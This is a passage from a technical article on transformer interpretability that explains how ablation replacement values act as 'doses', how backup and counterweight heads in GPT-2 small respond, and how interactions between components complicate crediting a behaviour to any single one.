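In a model without MLPs, this makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that head 1 adds $h_1$ to the stream $x$, and that a later head has a fixed attention pattern $A_2$ and a combined value and output matrix $W_2$. The later head writes $A_2 W_2 (x + h_1)$, so the final stream is

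$$x + h_1 + A_2 W_2\, x + A_2 W_2\, h_1 .$$

Zeroing head 1 removes exactly the two terms that contain $h_1$. If the attention pattern could change, $A_2$ would also depend on $h_1$, and the effects would not separate as cleanly. MLPs also prevent a clean separation because they are nonlinear.

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, all on small models, and mainly presented results from the pattern-preserving ones. They measured how well a model uses earlier context by comparing how well it predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the improvement between these tokens appeared to come from induction heads. They were less confident about models with MLPs, where interactions between heads and MLPs can also contribute to the improvement.

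Softmax can turn a small overlap in the residual stream into a large shift of attention. Comparing ablations with and without frozen attention patterns would show how much of a side effect depends on changes in attention. But freezing the patterns creates an unnatural state, because it combines patterns from the intact model with values from the ablated one. It can also hide a real response of the model, such as a backup head that starts to attend to a different name.

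### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts different replacement values on one scale, using the true-or-false task described earlier. The task used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the asserted fact. In each of four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, Ahmad and colleagues shifted one or two neurons, which they call the core. Replacing the core's value with its value from the other statement in the pair removed 53% to 57% of the average gap between the logits for "true" and "false".

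Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is $m = (a(x) + a(x'))/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta} .$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value for the opposite answer. If the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint $m$ is 2 for both. The contrast $\Delta$ is −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one.

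| Value put in | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Here, zero ablation pushes the neuron past its value for the opposite answer on the true statement and exaggerates the existing signal on the false statement. An experimenter who thinks of zero ablation as neutral removal would misread both results.

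Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference texts include equal numbers of true and false statements, but can be extreme for individual pairs. Suppose the average is 2 and another pair has activations of 2.9 and 2.5. The midpoint is 2.7 and the contrast is −0.4, so the average gives the first statement a dose of −3.5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. On the name task in GPT-2 small, mean ablation of name mover 9.6 gave doses outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9.

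Resample ablation varies most because its effect depends on which statement the substitute comes from. A substitute from a statement with the same answer gives a dose close to 1 and changes little, while one from a statement with the opposite answer gives a dose close to −1 and reverses the signal. Averaging over many substitutes combines these two quite different interventions.

The scale requires two opposite answers and a matched partner for every text. It also measures only one signal within a component, but an attention head can write many at once.

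### A nearly straight line

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later units respond to the dose. A unit here is one direction along which the model writes, such as a neuron's output or one part of a head's output. They chose the units whose output directions raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong". To measure a unit's contribution, they replaced its activation with its activation on the partner statement and recorded how much of the gap in favour of the correct answer disappeared. They dosed the core on both statements. A positive contribution supports the correct answer and a negative one opposes it.

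For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution is roughly

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

The term "own" is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral. The slope $\gamma$ measures how that contribution depends on the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a positive slope a relay because it passes the signal on, while a unit with a negative slope is a counterweight.

A neuron in the last layer of Mistral contributes −0.39 on its own and has a slope of −0.40. It lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the core is neutral, and by almost nothing when the core has the opposite value. An ablation that made the core neutral would therefore appear to trigger 0.40 logits of repair, although the neuron would still lower the correct answer's lead.

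A counterweight can support the correct answer in the intact model. One part of an attention head in Mistral has an own contribution of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it supports the correct answer by 0.22 when the model is intact and by 0.38 when the core has the opposite value. It resembles a backup that is already active before the ablation.

Of the 81 units after the core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. A nonzero slope doesn't show that a response is linear, so Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% of the variation at the new doses in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen.

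These tests show that the response is gradual, so it is unlikely that most of these units switch on only once the core's signal has gone. They do not show that the response is exactly linear, because both new doses lie between ones used before, and a curve through the three original points predicted the responses at those doses better than a straight line did. Beyond a dose of −1, the line is unreliable for most units, so the formula does not apply to the worked example of zero ablation, which has a dose of −2.

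Within that range, the formula explains why two ablations of the same component can produce different amounts of apparent repair. If a counterweight has a slope of −0.4, a dose of 0.5 raises its contribution by 0.2 and a dose of −1 raises it by 0.8. The slope is a property of the model, so it is the same in both cases. Only the dose differs, and it depends on the text and on the replacement value the experimenter chooses.

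### The same test in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name task, where other researchers had already chosen the heads. They used two name movers in layer 9 as the core and measured ten heads in the last two layers on 300 sentence pairs. Seven of the ten followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

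Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues dosed head 10.7 together with the core. Head 11.10 therefore seems to receive much of the signal indirectly, through another head that also responds. None of the ten earlier heads they tested had a reliable slope, as expected, because an ablation in layer 9 cannot affect the layers before it.

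The count of seven depends somewhat on the procedure. With the procedure used for the true-or-false task, all ten later heads had reliable slopes. Without the measurement on the intact model, two later heads no longer had reliable slopes, and one earlier head, which the core cannot influence, appeared to gain one.

### Does the slope measure overlap?

The size of a slope can be partly predicted from the weights. For each unit in the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the direction the core writes and the directions the unit reads. This similarity is the virtual weight between the core and the unit, adjusted for the lengths of the vectors. They then compared it with the similarity for 2,000 randomly chosen readers in the same layer. Units with greater alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73 overall and 0.55 to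 0.82 in the individual models.

The result bears on the overlap explanation because it links a unit's response to an ablation with the geometry of the stream. A unit that reads along the core's direction will respond when the core changes, whether or not the response is useful. The alignment does not predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates about as well with a unit's contribution in the intact model as with the slope, so it may partly reflect how much each unit matters to the answer.

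Much of this overlap looks learned. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the unit with the steepest slope was 18 to 34 standard deviations more aligned with the core than a typical reader in its layer, compared with 4.7 in Llama. Unrelated directions would rarely come close to the larger values by chance. Training could have produced such a strong link because it is useful, for instance in keeping the model from becoming overconfident, and then it would not count as interference.

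The choice of units makes a functional link even more likely, because all 81 write along directions related to truth or falsehood. Interference would be easier to find among the thousands of neurons unrelated to the task, which Ahmad and colleagues left out. They also studied only one task in the larger models, at the single token position where the model gives its answer.

For attention heads, the relevant overlap may be with their queries, which help determine where they attend. In GPT-2 small, the size of the slopes had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the alignment between the name movers' output and the later heads' queries, but almost no correlation with alignment to their keys or values. Ten heads are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is consistent with the attention changes that McDougall and colleagues observed. If this explanation is right, a pattern-preserving ablation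 of the name movers would suppress most of the later heads' response, because it holds their attention patterns fixed.

To separate function from interference, one could remove only the link between the core and a single counterweight and see whether the loss on ordinary text rises or falls. Turner and colleagues used this test on virtual weights in their one-layer model, but Ahmad and colleagues did not use it.

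## Removing components together, and what can be credited to one of them

Suppose that heads A and B can each supply the correct name, and that its logit rises by 2.0 if at least one of them does. Ablating either head alone leaves the logit unchanged, because the other still supplies the name, so an experimenter who tested each head separately would give both a score of zero. Ablating both together lowers the logit by 2.0.

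Heads that work in a chain cause the opposite error. If head B only passes on what head A writes, ablating A, B or both removes the full 2.0. The separate scores add up to 4.0, twice the effect of ablating both.

The interaction between two components is the loss from removing both, minus the losses from removing each alone:

$$I_{AB} = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B .$$

It is +2.0 for the two substitutes and −2.0 for the chain. Single ablations add up only if the interaction is zero.

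In GPT-2 small, the name movers and their backups behave like substitutes. Gong and colleagues zero-ablated them separately and together on sentences where the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single-head losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual losses, while the losses for random sets of the same size were roughly additive. Within each group, the joint loss is no larger than the sum of the individual losses. The excess comes from the interaction between the two groups, which is the total loss minus each group's joint loss, or 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits.

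### Scoring a head by what changes after a removal

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and almost half a million groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Conditional co-ablation, the method behind Gong and colleagues' normalisation experiment, starts from a group $S$ that the researcher already suspects of doing the job. It scores every other head $u$ by how much its effect grows once $S$ is gone:

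$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u) .$$

Here $z_0$ is the list of logits in the intact model, and the subscripts show which heads are missing. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. For small changes, this is about twice the KL divergence between the two predictions. It measures the change in the whole prediction, so computing it does not require the right answer.

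Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can miss a backup entirely. In their construction, $q$ is 1 while the main heads are present and 0 after their removal, and $a$ is the backup's activation. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,\big]\, w .$$

In the intact model $q$ is 1, so $a$ drops out. Ablating the backup therefore has no effect, and the gradient with respect to $a$ is zero. A useless head with the same activation would give the same two results. After the main heads are removed, the backup supplies $a\,w$, while the useless head still supplies nothing.

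They also show what the growth in a head's effect consists of. One can write the loss from removing any set of heads as a sum of the single-head effects and the interactions within every subset. Removing $u$ after $S$ costs $D_{S \cup u} - D_S$. Every term that does not involve $u$ appears in both losses and cancels. If $S$ contains two heads, $s$ and $t$, this leaves

$$D_{S \cup u} - D_S = D_u + I_{us} + I_{ut} + I_{ust} .$$

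Subtracting $D_u$ leaves the sum of all interactions between the candidate and the removed heads, without requiring a separate measurement of each one. Interactions can cancel each other, so a score near zero does not prove that a head has none.

With three name movers, each candidate has seven interaction terms. Measuring only the three pairwise terms takes 567 runs instead of 283 and finds the backups almost as well, so higher-order interactions seem to matter little here.

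### How well the score finds the backups

Gong and colleagues tested the score on the eight known backups, again using ROC-AUC, the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
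| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The subtraction matters because some heads have large effects whether or not the name movers are present. The result was similar with mean ablation (0.974) and resample ablation (0.961). All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a method could score well just by favouring late heads, but the ROC-AUC was still 0.909 among heads in those layers alone. Only four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight, so the ranking can narrow down the candidates but can't establish which heads are backups.

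The labels favour this kind of method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by removing the same name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to make a second list of five weak name-moving heads, and the score was even better at identifying those (0.983).

The proof about intact-model scores applies only to scores that treat each head separately. Comparing heads in the intact model can help identify the backups without any ablation. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers gives 0.93.

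The most useful control removed other heads in place of the name movers. Gong and colleagues sampled 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them hurt task performance and changed the prediction. Removing these groups gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40.

If the backups responded to any disturbance of this size, they should have ranked high after these removals too. They ranked slightly worse than chance, which is strong evidence that general disruption does not cause their response. The response depends on which heads are missing, but the control does not show whether it has a function, because the backups may read from directions that the name movers, unlike the other groups, happen to write along.

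To test whether the backups sustain the behaviour, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their intact values. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. But the documented backups accounted for only part of the recovery. Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. It raised the contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the copy-suppression head, slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39.

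The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Across twelve combinations of removed heads and prompt templates, the rank correlation between a head's score and its measured share of the repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads along with the ten heads that each method ranked highest. Averaged over model families, removing the ten chosen by conditional co-ablation did 6.7 times as much damage as removing ten random heads, compared with 6.9 times for the ten chosen by the best gradient-based score from the intact model. The advantage of conditional co-ablation on the name task therefore did not carry over to these models.

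### Interactions in activation patching

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found the same problem in activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another text. One can put the altered value into a normal run and see what is lost, or put the normal value into an altered run and see what returns. The two results differ by the interaction between the component and the rest of the model:

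$$\text{INT} = \big[Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)\big] - \big[Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\big] .$$

$Y$ is the logit difference. In each pair, the first number indicates the input to the rest of the model and the second indicates the input to the component, with 1 for the original text and 0 for the altered text.

The altered text used to test name mover 9.9 contained three unrelated names. Putting the head's altered value into the normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, but putting its normal value into the altered run raised the difference by 2.58. The interaction is −2.28 (the figures are rounded). Heads that detect repeated names showed the reverse pattern, since they mattered in the normal run, but restoring them did almost nothing when the rest of the model ran on a text without a repeated name.

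Interactions can reverse the effect of ablating a whole group of heads. Ablating the 118 heads outside the 26-head circuit for the name task lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. Ablating every head in the model therefore lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

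$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert \, \lVert\delta_B\rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert .$$

$\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and the last factor measures the curvature of the later computation. If the later computation were linear, the interaction would be zero and the effects would be additive, however much the two outputs overlapped.

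A neuron with a threshold shows why linearity matters. Suppose it receives 0.4 from each of two heads, subtracts 0.5 and applies a ReLU, so its output is 0.3. Removing either head or both reduces the output to zero, so the single losses add up to 0.6 but the joint loss is 0.3. With the same overlap but no threshold or ReLU, removing either head alone would reduce the output by 0.4, and removing both would reduce it by 0.8.

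Perpendicular subspaces prevent most interactions. Tracr, a tool that converts hand-written programs into transformer weights, gives each variable its own perpendicular subspace. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction in 99 of 129 such programs. The others can have interactions because some operations need two variables at once, such as comparing two counts. A large interaction therefore doesn't prove that there is accidental overlap.

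### How removing a head changes the next MLP

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives how removing a head changes the output of the MLP that follows it in the same layer. Let $r$ be the stream after the heads have written, $\eta$ the part that the ablation removes, and $g$ the normalisation followed by the MLP. Then

$$g(r-\eta) - g(r) = -Dg(r)\,\eta - R, \qquad \lVert R \rVert \le \Lambda \lVert \eta \rVert^2 .$$

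$Dg(r)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $r$, and $\Lambda$ is an upper bound on the curvature of $g$. For a small ablation, the change in $g$ is nearly linear in the vector the head wrote, and the error in this approximation shrinks with the square of that vector's size.

The derivative of the normalisation step separates overlap from rescaling. For a neuron that reads along $w$ after RMSNorm with divisor $s$, the input changes by roughly

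$$-\frac{1}{s}\left( w \cdot \eta \;-\; \frac{r \cdot \eta}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\; w \cdot r \right).$$

The term $w \cdot \eta$ is the overlap between the head's output and the direction the neuron reads. The other term is the rescaling, which depends on how far the head's output points along the stream. In the earlier example with the stream (3, 4), the neuron reads along (1, 0) and the removed head wrote the 4, so the overlap is zero. The formula gives a rise of 0.38 from rescaling alone, close to the true value of 0.40.

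Khemais tested an additive model of ablation on five small transformers whose task was to look up a value by its key. A marker showed whether the key was plain or had to be decoded first. Across 39 combinations of removed components, the additive prediction gave the right answer less often the further it was from the true result in logits (rank correlation −0.83).

Removing a single component can be misleading, as one of these transformers shows. Without one head, it decoded 93% of plain keys by mistake but still handled 96% of coded keys correctly. When Khemais also removed the MLP in the same layer, the model handled almost all plain keys correctly but treated 98% of coded keys as plain. One explanation is that the MLP does the decoding unless the head prevents it. Removing only the head would have shown a failure on plain keys and revealed little about the coded ones.

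*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) extends the analysis to components in different layers. In 1,440 measurements on the same small transformers, the median total interaction was 0.30 logits. The median was 0.31 logits for the part within layers and 0.59 for the part between layers. These two parts often partly cancelled, so the total can be small even when both parts are larger.

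### Are the backups dormant?

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the name movers fail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that they are counterweights, which already respond to the name movers in the intact model, so an ablation only reveals a link that was always active. The two columns of numbers compare measurements on six of the eight backups. The first is the slope of each head's contribution as the signal from two name movers varies, and the second is how much more the head helps the task once all three name movers are removed.

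| Backup head | Slope, from *Every Ablation Is a Dose* | Change in effect, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.127 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | 0.02 at most |
| 10.6 | −0.012 (not reliable) | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | −0.004 (not reliable) | 0.02 at most |

The two studies used different interventions, but in both, heads 11.2 and 10.2 responded much more than the rest. Head 11.2 was already active in the intact model, where it lowered the logit difference by 0.36. After the removal, it raised the difference by 0.24. Head 10.1 hardly responded in either study, so "backup" may be the wrong name for it.

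Gong and colleagues' own data also suggest a gradual response. They reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured the further loss from ablating a backup. Averaged over the eight backups, this further loss rose by almost equal amounts, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

A head can fit both descriptions, because "dormant" refers to its contribution in the intact model and "counterweight" to how that contribution changes as the name movers' signal weakens. Suppose a head's contribution is $0.2 - 0.2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the name movers carry no signal about the answer. The head contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.2 without the signal. The remaining disagreement is over whether a backup responds to the first slight weakening of the name movers or only after the signal falls below some threshold.

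The averages cannot show whether the backups act as counterweights or lie dormant until needed, because the average would rise smoothly even if each backup switched on abruptly at a different point on each sentence. An experiment could distinguish the two by starting from the intact model, weakening all three name movers in very small steps, and recording each backup's contribution on each sentence separately. The copy-suppression head would need to be held fixed, since some of the signal may reach the backups through it. A counterweight would respond from the first step, while a dormant backup's contribution would stay flat before rising.

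### What it means to credit a component

When researchers say that a component is responsible for a behaviour, they may mean at least four different things, and each meaning leads to a different conclusion about the name movers.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It contributes directly | Read its effect on the logits from the final stream | The three add 2.52 |
| It is necessary | Remove it from the intact model | The logit difference falls by 0.28 |
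| It is sufficient | Restore it in a run that lacks the behaviour | Head 9.9 alone adds 2.58 |
| It is replaceable | Remove it again, with its likely substitutes already gone | The loss rises from 0.28 to 1.00 |

The last figure is the joint loss of 1.30 minus the 0.30 loss from removing only the backups. All four results depend on the texts and the replacement value, and none is the head's "true" importance.

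Sufficiency and necessity can differ even when components don't interact. Suppose, in an example adapted from Khemais, that a model answers "yes" when the sum of two components' outputs is positive. Each component writes 1 on one text and −0.5 on another, so the sums are 2 and −1. On the second text, replacing one component's output with its value from the first gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which changes the answer. Setting that output to zero instead gives −0.5, which leaves the answer the same. Patching moves the sum by the difference between the component's values on the two texts, here 1.5, while ablation moves it by the size of the component's value on one text, here 0.5.

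The decomposition method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* defines importance more strictly. The important parts of a model must reproduce its output on a given text even when an adversary removes the unimportant ones in the most damaging combination. Two parts that can substitute for each other therefore can't both be called unimportant just because removing either one alone is harmless. But the requirement can still be met by counting only one of them as important, and it doesn't determine which one.

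### Heads, paths, features and parameters

Some side effects of removing a head look puzzling because a head is the wrong unit to study. The architecture sets its boundaries, and removing it removes all of its output for every component that reads it. Researchers have tried three main alternatives.

A path runs from one component to a particular input of another, such as from a name mover to the queries of a backup. Removing the head's output from only that input leaves it in place everywhere else, which helps to locate a side effect. But the path still carries everything the head writes, both useful and irrelevant. The signal may also reach the same place by another route. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream always carries earlier outputs around a component as well as into it. When the two routes meet at a nonlinear step, one cannot cleanly credit the result to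 either.

Features divide the activations by content, so they can separate two signals from one head or combine a signal that several heads write together. But features still overlap if they outnumber the dimensions. When two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, deleting everything along one also removes 9% of the reading along the other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also objects that methods based on activations usually replace part of the network with a simpler function of another form, which makes it hard to tell which weights perform the computation or whether the description will hold on other kinds of text.

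Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple parts,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} .$$

Each part reads along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along one direction, $U_c$. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, so the parts can handle features in superposition. A second network estimates each part's importance for every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours as few important parts as possible, while requiring the model's output to stay about the same when the others are removed. An extra term holds the remainder, so that it and the parts sum to the original weights.

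The method has worked on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its parts follow the model's computations and can cross the boundaries between heads, so removing one part could disable a single job of a head without affecting the others. But the parts still write to the same stream, so one part's output can overlap with a direction that an unrelated part reads. Dividing the model more finely makes this overlap easier to find but does not remove it. A single computation may also need several parts from different matrices, which researchers then have to group together.

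### Checking one surprising effect

Suppose an experimenter zero-ablates name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small and the model's loss on closing brackets rises by 0.20 nats, compared with 0.02 when a typical head in the same layer is ablated (both numbers are invented). The following checks would narrow down the cause.

| Check | Rise in loss | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0.20 | |
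| Replace the output with its average at each position | 0.08 | Much of the damage came from removing a constant |
| Also fix every normalisation divisor | 0.07 | Rescaling matters little |
| Also hold all later heads and MLPs at their intact outputs | 0.01 | The rest of the damage passes through later components |
| Let only the MLP in layer 10 respond | 0.05 | Most of it passes through this MLP |

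The experimenter should try several replacement values at the first step, including outputs from other texts and a constant fitted to do the least harm on texts with brackets.

The next check removes only the part of the head's output that overlaps with what the affected neurons read. The layer's 3,072 neurons can together read from every direction in the stream, so the experimenter must first choose a few. Suppose 20 neurons account for most of the change on one half of the texts. On the other half, the experimenter projects the head's deviation from its average onto the space spanned by those neurons' 20 reading directions, and subtracts the result from the input to this MLP alone. If this raises the loss by 0.04, and subtracting a random part of the same length does not raise it, the head's removal does its damage through the overlap.

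That still does not make it interference. A random output would have about 20/768, or 2.6%, of its squared length in this space, so a share of 15% would suggest that training had strengthened the link. The rise in loss also suggests that the head has a second function, since removing interference would not normally make the model worse.

Finally, the experimenter removes the head together with its suspected backups. Conditional co-ablation can suggest candidates if the experimenter runs it on texts with brackets, since the backups for names may have nothing to do with brackets. Suppose removing the candidates alone raises the loss by 0.02, and removing them with head 9.9 raises it by 0.25. Removing head 9.9 alone raised it by 0.08, so the separate effects add up to only 0.10. If equally large groups of heads from the same layers show no such excess when removed with head 9.9, other heads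 had been compensating for its removal, and the original ablation understated its role in closing brackets.

The checks can interact, so their order can change how much of the damage is credited to each cause. For example, if the experimenter fixes the divisors before choosing a replacement value, rescaling might account for more of the damage than the 0.01 in the table. The experimenter should repeat the main checks in a different order and, if the shares change, report the range.
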